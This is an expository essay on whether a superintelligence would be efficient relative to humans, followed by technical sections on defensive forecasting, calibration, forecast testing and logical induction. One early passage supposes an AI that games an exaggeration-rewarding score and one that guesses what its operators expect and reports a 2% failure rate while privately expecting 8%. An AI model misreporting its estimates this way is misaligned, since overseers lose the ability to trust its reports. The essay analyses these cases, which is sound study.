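A commenter on the Arbital entry offers a proof by contradiction that a superintelligence would be efficient relative to humans. The commenter assumes that an AI corrects any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own forecasts. If a human could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could predict it too, and would already have corrected it.

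The proof has a gap. An AI can be better than humans at finding its own errors in general and still miss one that some human finds, just as the person who won $6 in the earlier example could be the worse forecaster overall. The argument needs something closer to what Arbital assumes about the star:

1. Any evidence or reasoning that reveals an error to a human is open to the AI.
2. The AI carries out that reasoning.
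3. It corrects the errors it finds.
4. It reports the corrected estimate.

Private information is the plainest exception to premise 1. Suppose a company has 200 employees, and an AI gives each of them a 2% chance of resigning this month. Four resign, so the AI is calibrated, and perhaps nobody could do better from the company's records. But each of the four knew her own plans, and could have bought a ticket for 2 cents that paid a dollar if she resigned. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot infer a fact from records that contain no trace of it. The star example favours the argument because nobody has private information about the star. The argument therefore supports at most something like Fama's semi-strong form, in which the AI is efficient relative to people who have no evidence that it lacks.

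The AI must also be able to represent the truth. According to Arbital, an efficient agent must be able to learn a model at least as accurate as any that a human or a human institution uses. Suppose the forecaster who said 50% every day, while it rained on every odd day, was a program that assumes a fixed chance of rain and only estimates what it is. More days of data would only make the program more confident that the chance is 50%. A faster computer would not help, because the pattern is not among the hypotheses the program considers. An AI that learns from human writing has less of this problem, since it can pick up a hypothesis once somebody publishes it, but until then whoever thought of it has an advantage.

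Premise 2 depends on how much computation the AI spends on each question. An AI that answers a million questions a day may spend a second on each, while a specialist spends a week on one. The AI could have followed the specialist's reasoning but did not, and it may have been right to save the effort, like the person who left ten errors in place.

Whether an AI corrects its errors depends on what its training rewards. Suppose its developers score it by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. An AI that fully optimized this score would announce 100% whenever it thought an event more likely than not. If its best estimate was 60%, anyone could sell it tickets for $1 that pay $1 if the event happens, and gain 40 cents on each on average. More capability would only make the AI better at exploiting this scoring rule.

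An AI may also have a good estimate and announce a different one for strategic reasons. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* warns that an AI with a realistic model of human psychology could guess which results its operators expect to see, and arrange to show them. Suppose it privately expects 8% of a type of project to fail and reports 2%. Its private estimates might be efficient relative to every human, but its reports are not, because a person who keeps records will find that these projects fail four times as often as reported. If the outcomes never become known, she can correct the figure only by guessing why the AI would misreport it and by how much. Bets and scores test what a system reports, so any claim of efficiency based on them applies only to its reports.

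The argument therefore works for questions like the star, where the evidence is public, the reasoning takes little effort relative to the stakes, and the AI benefits from being honest and accurate. For an actual AI, we can find out how many questions meet these conditions only by measuring.

### Corporations and markets

Some people reply that corporations are already superintelligent agents. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations, together with their computers, count as intelligent. Economists model them as having preferences, and they have great power to get what they prefer. The essay also mentions AI risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser's objection that organizations are less versatile than individual people.

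Arbital rejects the comparison because corporations are not instrumentally efficient. A company's share price often rises when the company fires its chief executive or abandons another mistake that investors had recognised for years. The mistake persisted because investors could not profit by correcting it themselves. If corporations were instrumentally efficient, the entry argues, we could get the best nuclear plant that any human can imagine by paying a corporation under a well-designed contract.

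AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* takes a middle position. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence, which come from speed, quality of thought, and many minds working together. Corporations come closest to the third, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than present human groups.

A corporation can be far more capable than any of its employees and still be inefficient relative to one of them. It can build an airliner, which no engineer could do alone. But if it announces that the airliner will be ready in June, an engineer who works on the wings may know that it will be late. The company uses the engineer's labour, but its forecast leaves out what the engineer knows. An internal prediction market would let the engineer bet on the delay, but Arbital notes that most corporations do not run one.

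Markets are better at pooling knowledge, but it is doubtful that they are agents. Suppose an outsider offers two deals to a market whose only members are Alice and Bob. In the first, Alice pays $1 and Bob receives $2. In the second, Bob pays $1 and Alice receives $2. Accepting both would leave each of them a dollar richer, but if they consider each deal separately, Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second. The outsider cannot drain money from them, but they miss a guaranteed gain that an instrumentally efficient agent would take. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance to accept both deals, so a market may behave more like an efficient agent if its members are good at making such agreements.

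### Do safety arguments need efficiency?

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, objected to the emphasis on efficiency in a comment on the Arbital entry. In his experience, very few arguments about superintelligence depend on it, and they usually concern systems that are smarter than humans in only some ways. He argued that neither the safety problem nor the system's economic value changes in kind when a system becomes "smarter in every way." Crossing that threshold mainly makes it harder for humans to contribute anything useful.

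This seems right about danger, since an AI that can break into a power company's network is just as dangerous if it forecasts elections badly. In Arbital's own list of advanced abilities, efficiency relative to human civilization is sufficient but not necessary for an AI to anticipate any tactic a human has thought of.

Christiano also argued that the assumption makes the safety problem easier. One plausible reason is that an AI at least as good as its operators at predicting human reactions would know what they would object to, so its designers would not need to guard against simple misunderstanding. An AI that excels at engineering but understands people badly is harder to plan for. A commenter on Arbital's list makes the related complaint that Yudkowsky often describes the problems as hard precisely for agents that are not yet epistemically efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour.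 Christiano was willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate as a first step, and traced many of the disagreements with Yudkowsky to this assumption.

Christiano thought the dispute about whether corporations are efficient missed the point of the analogy between corporations and AI. In his view, asking how to align an organization with human values is about as reasonable as asking how to align an AI, and many solutions might work for both. This would hold even if corporations were epistemically efficient.

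Yudkowsky conceded in reply that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. But Yudkowsky maintained that we should expect efficiency from enough cognitive power, that it has understandable precedents in market prices and game-playing programs, and that it separates important superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations. Yudkowsky also wrote that an AI which is not efficient at chess cannot play superhuman chess. This seems to conflict with the entry the reply defends, which describes programs that play far better than any human and still make mistakes humans can see. The two statements are consistent only if Yudkowsky meant efficiency relative to ordinary players.

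Yudkowsky argues that efficiency gives a short answer to bad predictions about very capable AI. For example, suppose someone predicts that a paperclip-making AI will trade with humans because humans are productive and trade would yield many paperclips. If we can think of a plan that would yield more, we should doubt the prediction, since an efficient AI would have found that plan too. We cannot conclude that the AI will follow our plan, because it may know of a better one or of a flaw in ours. This answer is much weaker when the prediction is about an AI with uneven abilities, since such an AI might have overlooked the plan.

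## Forecasting so that a fixed class of traders cannot profit

Yudkowsky's AI would be efficient relative to humans because it reasons better than they do. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can also become efficient relative to a class of traders if she knows in advance how each of them will bet. She works out which forecasts would let them profit and announces one that would not.

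### Following the best expert

A simpler task is to match the scores of a group of experts. Every evening *N* experts each state a probability of rain, and a forecaster who knows nothing about weather must combine them. She starts by giving every expert the same weight, and announces the weighted average of their probabilities. After each day she multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the weather that occurred. Suppose there are two experts, and on the first evening they say 80% and 40%, so she says 60%. If it rains, the first expert now has twice the weight of the second. If they say 30% and 60% the next evening, she says 40%.

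Her regret is how much worse her total score is than that of the best expert in hindsight. Under the logarithmic score, it can never exceed ln *N*, the natural logarithm of the number of experts. This is because, with these weights, the product of the probabilities she gave to each day's actual weather equals the average of the experts' products, calculated the same way. Her product is therefore at least 1/*N* of the best expert's, and taking logarithms turns that factor into a difference of at most ln *N*.

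Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, use a slightly different formula for the weights and the forecast to derive a bound of (ln *N*)/2 on total regret under the Brier score. The bound does not grow with the number of questions *T*, so the average regret is at most (ln *N*)/(2*T*). With 100 experts and 1,000 questions, the total regret is at most 2.3 and the average at most 0.0023. If the best expert scores 0.2000 on average, the forecaster scores at most 0.2023. Even a million experts would raise the bound on average regret only to 0.0069. With 100 experts but only 50 questions, the bound is 0.046, which is too loose to be of much use.

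These bounds hold for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to make her score badly. But Perdomo and Recht stress that such forecasts are only as good as the baseline. If the best of the 100 experts scores 0.25, which anybody can achieve by always forecasting 50%, she is guaranteed only a score no worse than 0.2523.

Low regret is also weaker than efficiency. The forecaster who said 60% on 200 questions lost $6 to someone with a worse Brier score. To prevent such losses, she can add experts who adjust her forecast after seeing it, for instance by adding 12 percentage points on certain questions. According to Perdomo and Recht, the same bounds cover these "second-guessing" experts. An adjustment that improves the score corresponds to a profitable bet, so if she has low regret against many adjustments, traders can make little profit by betting on them.

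### Choosing a price at which nobody gains

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, deal with the traders directly. Each round of their game has three steps:

1. A trader announces a rule *S*(*p*), the number of tickets to buy (or, if negative, to sell) at each possible forecast *p*.
2. The forecaster announces *p*.
3. The outcome *y* becomes known (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), and the trader gains *S*(*p*)(*y* − *p*).

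The rule must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast produces only a tiny change in the number of tickets. The forecaster then proceeds as follows:

- If *S*(*p*) is zero for some *p*, she announces that *p*. The trader buys nothing and gains nothing.
- If *S*(*p*) is positive for every *p*, she announces 100%. The trader pays $1 for tickets that pay $1 at most.
- If *S*(*p*) is negative for every *p*, she announces 0%. The trader gives tickets away for nothing.

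No other case is possible, because a continuous rule that is positive at one forecast and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. The trader therefore gains nothing in any round, whatever the weather. The forecaster can find the zero by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Vovk and colleagues used ten halvings, which locate it to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

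Suppose Ann thinks rain has an 80% chance and would buy 10 × (0.8 − *p*) tickets at price *p*, while Ben thinks it has a 50% chance and would buy 20 × (0.5 − *p*). The forecaster adds the two rules to get 18 − 30*p* and, like an auctioneer, picks the price at which purchases and sales balance. That price is 60%, where the sum is zero, so Ann buys two tickets and Ben sells two. If it rains, Ann gains 80 cents and Ben loses the same amount. If it stays dry, Ann loses $1.20 and Ben gains the same amount.

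This defence stops Ann and Ben from gaining as a pair, but either of them could still gain at the other's expense. To limit this, the forecaster gives each trader an imaginary account and lets them bet only what is in it. Suppose 100 traders start with one cent each, $1 in total. The total never grows and no account can fall below zero, so no account can hold more than $1, which is 100 times what each trader started with, however many questions they bet on. A trader who wins also has a larger account, and so more influence on the next forecast.

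From this limit we can calculate the forecaster's tolerance. Suppose a trader's strategy calls for buying or selling up to one ticket on each question, and the account follows it on a small scale, trading up to 0.02 tickets for each dollar it holds. By an inequality that Vovk and colleagues use, the strategy earns on average at most

(ln 100)/(0.02 × *T*) + 0.02

dollars per question. That is 4.3 cents over 10,000 questions. Over a million questions, with stakes a tenth as large, it is 0.43 cents. The same construction can handle an endless list of traders, and logicians have extended it to bets on mathematical statements.

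### A weak class gives weak forecasts

A forecaster who defends only against unsophisticated traders may make very bad forecasts. Suppose the only trader checks whether it has rained more often overall than the forecasts implied, and if so buys tickets at any price. Perdomo and Recht show that the forecaster's best defence is to say 0% on the first day, then 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one. The sum of her forecasts then differs from the number of wet days by at most one. But if wet and dry days alternate, she is wrong every day after the first, and her Brier score approaches 1, the worst possible. Her forecasts are still efficient relative to that trader, who looks only at the overall total.

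Better forecasts require a more varied class of traders. If a trader who bets only when the forecast is close to 70% cannot profit, the event must happen on about 70% of those days. A set of such traders covering every value from 0% to 100% makes the forecaster calibrated. Vovk and colleagues point out that she could be calibrated while ignoring all other information about the day, such as the air pressure. They suggest adding traders whose stakes also depend on that information, which makes her calibrated within subgroups of days.

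Vovk and colleagues tested the calibrated version on artificial data. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the running frequency of ones. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, whereas the running frequency of ones would still have been about 25% after the last zero. When the ones began, the forecasts started to rise but stayed around 50% for a while. The traders who bet on past errors were enough to produce this adjustment, even though nobody had programmed in the possibility that the pattern would change.

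### Weather that contradicts the forecast

The continuity requirement excludes a trader who can beat any fixed forecasting rule. The statistician Philip Dawid described a sequence in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A trader who buys one ticket at any forecast below 50% and sells one at any other forecast gains at least 50 cents every day. This trader's rule jumps from +1 to −1 at 50% without passing through zero, so the forecaster has no safe choice.

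Dawid had asked whether any set of initial beliefs would give calibrated forecasts on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none would. For any set of initial beliefs, one can construct a sequence of wet and dry days in which the frequency of rain after each forecast differs from the forecast.

One solution is to allow only continuous traders, whose bets change only slightly when the forecast changes slightly. Against Dawid's weather, a forecaster who defends against a full set of continuous traders announces probabilities ever closer to 50%, some slightly below and some slightly above. It rains on the days when the forecast is below 50% and not on the others. Somebody who could distinguish 49.999% from 50.001% would get rich, but Vovk and colleagues note that nobody who reads the forecasts with finite precision could detect the fault.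 The restriction matters little in practice, since real traders seldom have a reason to reverse their bets over a thousandth of a percentage point.

The other solution is to choose the forecast partly at random. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin and says 49% or 51%, and the weather cannot depend on the toss. Dawid's trader buys at 49% and sells at 51%. Whether or not it rains, the trader gains 51 cents half the time and loses 49 cents half the time, for an expected gain of 1 cent. The forecaster can reduce this gain by choosing two forecasts that are closer together. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, shows that one can derive the random solution by smoothing out the jumps in the trader's rule and then applying the continuous solution.

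Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain that a forecaster who relies on a coin toss loses her guarantee if whoever determines the outcome sees the final forecast first. If she relies on continuity instead, her guarantee holds for any outcome, even after she has announced her forecast.

### Calibration on any sequence

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. Their later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a proof based on game theory. In the game, Nature picks the weather for the next *n* days, possibly by lottery, and the forecaster tries to be calibrated. If Nature had to announce its lottery first, the forecaster could calculate the true probability of rain each day, round it to a convenient value and be nearly calibrated,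 so no lottery defeats every forecasting method. The minimax theorem, proved by John von Neumann in 1928, implies that it makes no difference in such a game who announces a lottery first. The forecaster must therefore have a lottery of her own that keeps her nearly calibrated whatever the weather.

This argument proves that a method exists but does not show how to construct it. Foster and Hart give one that needs only a table of past forecasts. For each forecast, such as 60%, the forecaster records the number of wet days minus the number she predicted. Suppose she has said 60% on 20 days, of which 14 were wet, two more than the 12 she predicted. She has also said 70% on 20 days, of which 11 were wet, three fewer than the 14 she predicted. She now chooses between 60% and 70% at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of these errors, so she says 60% with probability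 3/5 and 70% with probability 2/5.

The benefit shows in the sum of the squares of the two errors, which starts at 4 + 9 = 13. If she said 60% without randomizing and it rained, the sum would rise by 1.76. If she said 70% without randomizing and it stayed dry, it would rise by 4.69. With the random choice, the expected rise is 0.37 if it rains and 0.65 if it does not. Repeating this method keeps balancing small errors in one direction against small errors in the other, and a finer grid of forecasts makes the remaining miscalibration as small as she likes. Foster and Hart remark that "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting, because the method repairs the past record and makes no prediction about tomorrow.

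Forecasts take a long time to become calibrated in this sense. Foster and Vohra's bound on the total calibration error over *T* days grows like *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 over a million days, or an average of one percentage point per day. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T<sup>2/3</sup>* (2026) credits Dagan and colleagues with the first proof of slower growth, in 2025, but does not state how much slower. If we measure calibration with smooth traders instead, the error grows only like the square root of *T*, about 1,000 over a million days. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that no method can improve on this rate against every sequence.

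Forecasts produced in this way are useful to people who act on them. Suppose a farmer always takes the action that would be best if the stated probability of rain were true. Foster and Hart prove that if the forecasts are calibrated, then in the long run no other single action would have served the farmer better on the days with a given forecast. This holds for any farmer whose costs from rain and drought are bounded. But the farmer might do far better with forecasts that separate wet days from dry ones more sharply.

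### Passing a test without knowledge

Some tests are so weak that a forecaster can pass them without looking at any data. Perdomo and Recht describe one for forecasts of quantities. Suppose an employer asks a forecaster to name a temperature each day, and wants the actual temperature to exceed the named one on 10% of days. The forecaster can say 1,000 degrees on nine days out of ten and −1,000 degrees on the tenth. The actual temperature will then exceed the forecast on exactly 10% of days.

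We might hope that a cleverer test would expose such a forecaster. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that under broad conditions none can. The conditions, as Foster and Vohra state them, are as follows:

- The test looks at the forecasts and the outcomes, and returns a pass or a fail after a fixed, finite number of days.
- A forecaster who states the true probabilities passes with high probability, say 95%, whatever the true probabilities are.
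- The forecaster knows the test and may randomise.

Under these conditions, some forecasting method passes the test with at least 95% probability on every sequence of outcomes, even if its user knows nothing about the weather. The proof resembles the one for calibration. If the weather were picked by a lottery and the forecaster knew which one, she could pass by stating its probabilities, because the test has to pass someone who states the true probabilities. So no lottery defeats her, and a version of the minimax theorem then implies that a single method works for every sequence of outcomes.

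Keeping the test secret may not help. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster who does not know which of several acceptable tests she faces can treat the mixture as a single test, to which the theorem also applies. Shmaya extended the result to tests that may take infinitely long to produce a verdict, as long as they use only the forecasts actually made and satisfy a mild mathematical condition.

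Each known way around the theorem drops one of its conditions. The examiner can demand the forecaster's whole theory at the start, including what she would forecast after every possible history. The examiner can also assume that the weather follows one of a limited family of patterns, but if that assumption is false, a forecaster who knows the probabilities may fail.

Comparing forecasters is more practical. In 2008, Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when a rival made a particular forecast. In the earlier example with rain on every odd day, the forecaster who always says 50% fails this test, because she is wrong by 50 points on the days when her rival says 100%. According to Foster and Vohra, an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing, since she does not know in advance what her rival will say. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed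 that when nobody in the group knows the truth, all of them can produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test.

### The cost of passing

Sandroni's theorem places no limit on how much computation the ignorant forecaster needs. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, showed that the forecaster can need a very large amount of computation even when the test is quick to run.

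Their main example uses prime factors. The outcomes, written as zeros and ones, spell out a number followed by a list of other numbers. For instance, they might spell out 15 and then 5 and 3. The examiner proceeds as follows:

1. If the list is not the correct prime factorisation of the first number, the forecaster passes.
2. If it is correct, the examiner multiplies together the probabilities that the forecaster gave to each digit of the list as it appeared.
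3. If the product is at least 5%, the forecaster passes. Otherwise she fails.

A forecaster who states the true probabilities fails only if the list that appears had less than a 5% chance. Each number has only one correct list, so this happens less than 5% of the time. The test therefore meets Sandroni's conditions, so some method must pass it without access to the true probabilities.

But that method has to pass on every sequence, including those in which a huge number is followed by its correct factors. It must therefore give the correct factors of any number a probability of at least 5%. Anyone could then factor a number by generating digits at random with the stated probabilities and multiplying the results to check them. This would take at most about 20 attempts on average. No published method factors very large numbers quickly on an ordinary computer, and much of today's encryption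 depends on this. Fortnow and Vohra also construct a quick test that is even harder to pass, because an ignorant forecaster would have to solve any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

They prove a more general result by the same trick as Dawid's. For any forecasting program with a limited running time, there is a sequence in which the program gives each outcome a probability of at most one half. It therefore gives the first ten outcomes together a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. An examiner with somewhat more computing time than the program can construct this sequence and, if it occurs, fail anyone who gave it a tiny probability. The true forecaster almost always passes, because a sequence to which she gives a tiny probability almost never occurs.

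These results only partly restore the idea of testing for knowledge. The factoring test catches an ignorant forecaster only if the outcomes contain factorisations, which weather data do not. If the outcomes are random digits, almost every forecaster passes. Fortnow and Vohra rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to pass every quick test on every sequence. A forecaster can still pass the common tests quickly, since the table of past errors that produces calibration takes almost no computing time. Foster and Vohra conclude that in practice we should be sceptical when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

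Passing a test is therefore good evidence that the traders it represents cannot profit, but much weaker evidence that the forecaster understands anything. How much weaker depends on which traders are in the class. If a forecaster defends against 100 traders and one is a skilled meteorologist, she must come close to the meteorologist's forecasts or let that trader's account grow to its limit. Her forecasts then contain knowledge of the weather, all of which comes from the meteorologist.

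For the same reason, a forecaster cannot easily make her forecasts efficient relative to all humans. She needs to know what each trader would stake at every possible price before she announces her forecast, and people have not written down such a rule. If she asked them to submit one, she would be running a market. She also needs outcomes to keep arriving. In the example above, reaching a tolerance of 4.3 cents took 10,000 resolved questions.

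## Logical induction

A forecaster has logical uncertainty about a statement when what she knows already settles whether it is true, but she has not yet worked out the answer. For example, she could have a computer work out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, but until she does, 10% seems a sensible probability. Uncertainty about tomorrow's weather is different, because she cannot resolve it by thinking harder.

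*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extended the betting approach to such questions. It describes an algorithm that sets a price for every statement in a formal mathematical language, and proves that no fast trading rule can make unlimited gains at those prices while risking only a limited loss.

### Why standard probability does not help

The forecaster cannot say 10% under the standard rules of probability, which require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, the statement that it is a 7 is a theorem, and a theorem follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. She must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, she must say 0% by the same reasoning, so she can obey the rules only if she already knows the answer.

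Dutch book arguments lead to the same demand. If the digit is a 7 and she sells a ticket on it for 10 cents, she is certain to lose 90 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that she doesn't to guarantee a profit from her. To be safe from every bookmaker, she would have to know every logical consequence of her beliefs.

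The physicist Matt Leifer reads the classical argument differently. Commenting on Aaronson's *Stuff That's Happened* (2016), he argues that a rational person only has to refuse bets that she believes are certain to lose. A mathematician can then bet on an unproved conjecture without being irrational, even if the conjecture turns out to be a theorem. Leifer accepts that this also gives up some of the usual mathematics, since she has to treat two statements as mutually exclusive only if she believes they are. His reading removes the demand for omniscience, but it still lets her say 90% for the digit. We would like a theory that rules out 90%, at least if she says it about thousands of such digits.

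### The criterion

In Garrabrant and colleagues' setting, answers arrive slowly from a *deductive process*, a program that publishes a finite list of statements each day and never withdraws any. In their standard example, it publishes on day *n* every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The process is like a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

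Each day, a second program sets a price between $0 and $1 for a ticket on every statement in the language. Aaronson calls these tickets "mathematical truth futures".

The traders are also programs. On day *n*, a trader produces a formula that gives the number of tickets it will buy or sell on each of finitely many statements, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. It has to meet two conditions:

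- It must produce the formula in a number of steps that is polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or 5*n*³. It therefore gets more time to think each day, but not exponentially more.
- The number of tickets must vary continuously with the prices. As in defensive forecasting, there might otherwise be no safe price to announce.

A trader can be very simple. One example compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, "it is not the case that it is not the case that…". If the statement costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 45, the trader buys 0.05 tickets on the statement and sells 0.05 on the double negation. It needs no information about what the statement means.

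We also need a way to value tickets that have not yet paid. Some never will, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove the statement. A world that is still open is a way of labelling every statement true or false that agrees with what the deductive process has published so far and with the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". It may contain a contradiction that the deductive process has not yet exposed. A trader's cash and tickets have a definite value in each open world, and Garrabrant and colleagues call these values the trader's plausible net worth.

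Let *D*<sub>n</sub> be the list of statements published by day *n*, *H*<sub>n</sub> the trader's cash and tickets after that day's trade, and *W*(*H*<sub>n</sub>) their value in world *W*. The trader *exploits* the prices if the values *W*(*H*<sub>n</sub>), over all days *n* and all worlds *W* consistent with *D*<sub>n</sub>, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no trader that meets the two conditions exploits it.

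Suppose a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, a trader buys one a day, and the deductive process publishes the statement on day 10. On day 9, the trader is down $4.50 in an open world where the statement is false. From day 10 on, every ticket is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and exploits the prices.

A trader can also gain from tickets that never pay. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, for $5 total. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", at least one of A and B is true in every open world, so the tickets are worth at least $10 in each.

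### Constructing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm has three parts, called Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

Given a budget of *b* dollars, Budgeter scales down a trader's trades as needed so that the trader cannot lose more than *b* dollars in any open world. Suppose the budget is $5 and the trader has already lost $3 in some open world. If today's trade could lose another $4 in that world, Budgeter halves it. Traders that would never have lost *b* dollars trade as before.

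TradingFirm combines all the traders into one. It lists every permitted trader by pairing each computer program with each polynomial and stopping the program after the number of steps the polynomial allows. The trader in position *k* joins on day *k*. Because the budget each trader needs is not known in advance, the firm includes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, and so on. It multiplies the trades of each copy by 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>, where *b* is the copy's budget, so all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on the others.

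MarketMaker sets the day's prices after it receives the firm's formula. For a single statement, it could find the price at which purchases and sales balance, as the forecaster did with Ann and Ben. But demand for one ticket may depend on the price of another, so MarketMaker has to balance all the statements at once. Suppose tickets on a statement and its negation cost *p* and *q* dollars, and the firm has two traders. The first gives the statement an 80% chance and buys 0.8 − *p* tickets on it. The second uses only the fact that exactly one of the two is true, and buys 1 − *p* − *q* tickets on each. Total demand is zero for both tickets only when *p* is 80 cents and *q* is 20 cents. Neither trader alone would fix the negation's price at 20 cents, since the first does not trade the negation and the second's demand depends only on the sum of the two prices.

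For the general case, MarketMaker uses a rule for adjusting prices. As Fletcher (2017) explains in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, the rule raises the price of a statement if the firm would buy tickets on it and lowers the price if the firm would sell:

new price = old price + number of tickets the firm would buy, but never below 0 or above 1.

The firm's trades vary continuously with the prices, so the adjusted prices do too. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it cannot gain in any world.

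A computer may be unable to write these prices exactly, so MarketMaker tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which, in any world, the firm gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars from its trade on day *n*. The firm's total gain therefore never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. Since the firm does not exploit the prices, no trader on its list does either.

We can also calculate a limit on each trader's gain. If a copy with weight 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup> gained more than 3 × 2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup> dollars, the firm would be up by more than $1 even if the other copies lost the full $2. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $5, the limit is about $98,000. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, it has 33 digits. The limits are finite, as the criterion requires, but they offer little practical protection against a trader far down the list.

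The algorithm can compute the prices for any day in finite time, but it is far too slow to use in practice. MarketMaker has to check each candidate list of prices in every relevant world, and 100 statements with no known connection between them give more than 10<sup>30</sup> worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and prices. They describe logical inductors as a theoretical model that is not intended for practical use.

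For any logical inductor, however fast its algorithm, no computable rule gives, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. A program could use such a rule to decide which statements are theorems, and logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for arithmetic.

### A trader who profits from unrecognised theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of the properties of logical inductors by describing, for each one, a trader that would exploit the prices if that property failed. One such property is that the prices can reflect a pattern long before the proofs are available.

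Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every number we give it, but the axioms cannot prove this for all numbers at once. Let statement *n* be "given the number *n*, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each statement is quick to write down, and we can prove it by running the program, but the program may be so slow that the proof of statement *n* arrives only on day 2<sup>*n*</sup> or later. The price of statement *n* on day *n* still tends to $1 as *n* grows. The same is true for any list of theorems φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub>, … that a program can generate in polynomial time.

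To prove this, suppose it is false. Then there is some margin, say 10 cents, such that the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day *n* is below 90 cents on infinitely many days. Consider a trader that does the following on day *n*:

1. It spends a limited number of steps checking which earlier statements on the list the deductive process has settled.
2. It adds up the tickets it holds on statements that it has not yet found to be settled. Call this total *u*.
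3. It buys 1 − *u* tickets on φ<sub>n</sub> if the price is 90 cents or less, and none if the price is 95 cents or more. In between, it buys a proportional amount, so at 92.5 cents it buys half of 1 − *u*.

This trader meets both conditions. It can generate the list quickly, its checks have a time limit, and its purchases vary continuously with the price.

The trader can lose at most $1. It never holds more than one ticket in total on statements that it has not found to be settled, and that ticket cost less than $1. Its other tickets are on statements that the deductive process has already established, so each is worth $1 in every open world, and each cost at most 95 cents.

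The trader's gains have no limit. If it bought only a finite number of tickets over all time, there would be some day after which it bought less than half a ticket in total. The deductive process eventually settles all the statements before that day, and the trader eventually confirms this, so *u* falls below one half and stays there. But on some later day *n* the price of φ<sub>n</sub> is below 90 cents again, and the trader buys more than half a ticket, which is a contradiction. The trader therefore buys an unlimited number of tickets. At most one of them is unsettled at any time, and each of the others has earned at least 5 cents. The trader therefore exploits the prices, which is impossible if they are a logical inductor.

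The trader needs no information about whether or why the statements are true. It only has to be on the list of all traders. It can also wait indefinitely. If the proof of φ<sub>50</sub> takes a billion years, the trader holds its ticket until then and buys another afterwards. Buyers on Polymarket expect a return for tying up their money for a few months, but the criterion does not discount a trader's profits for delay.

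The price of statement 2*n* on day *n* also tends to $1, just as the price of statement *n* does, because a program can also generate the even-numbered statements quickly. The same holds for statement *n*² or any other polynomial in *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this kind of learning to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

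### Other properties, and when they hold

The other properties also concern the long run. Some hold only in the limit, so they describe only where the price of a given statement ends up after unlimited time. Others hold "in a timely manner", as Garrabrant and colleagues put it. For a list of statements, the error in the price of statement *n* on day *n* shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Even a timely property doesn't give a date by which the error will be small. For example, we could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a finite amount in one day.

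The price of every statement **converges** to a limit. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The trader would have to hold no more than one ticket at a time, because if it bought ten tickets in the first round, a hundred in the second and a thousand in the third, it would make money in each round but its possible losses would have no bound.

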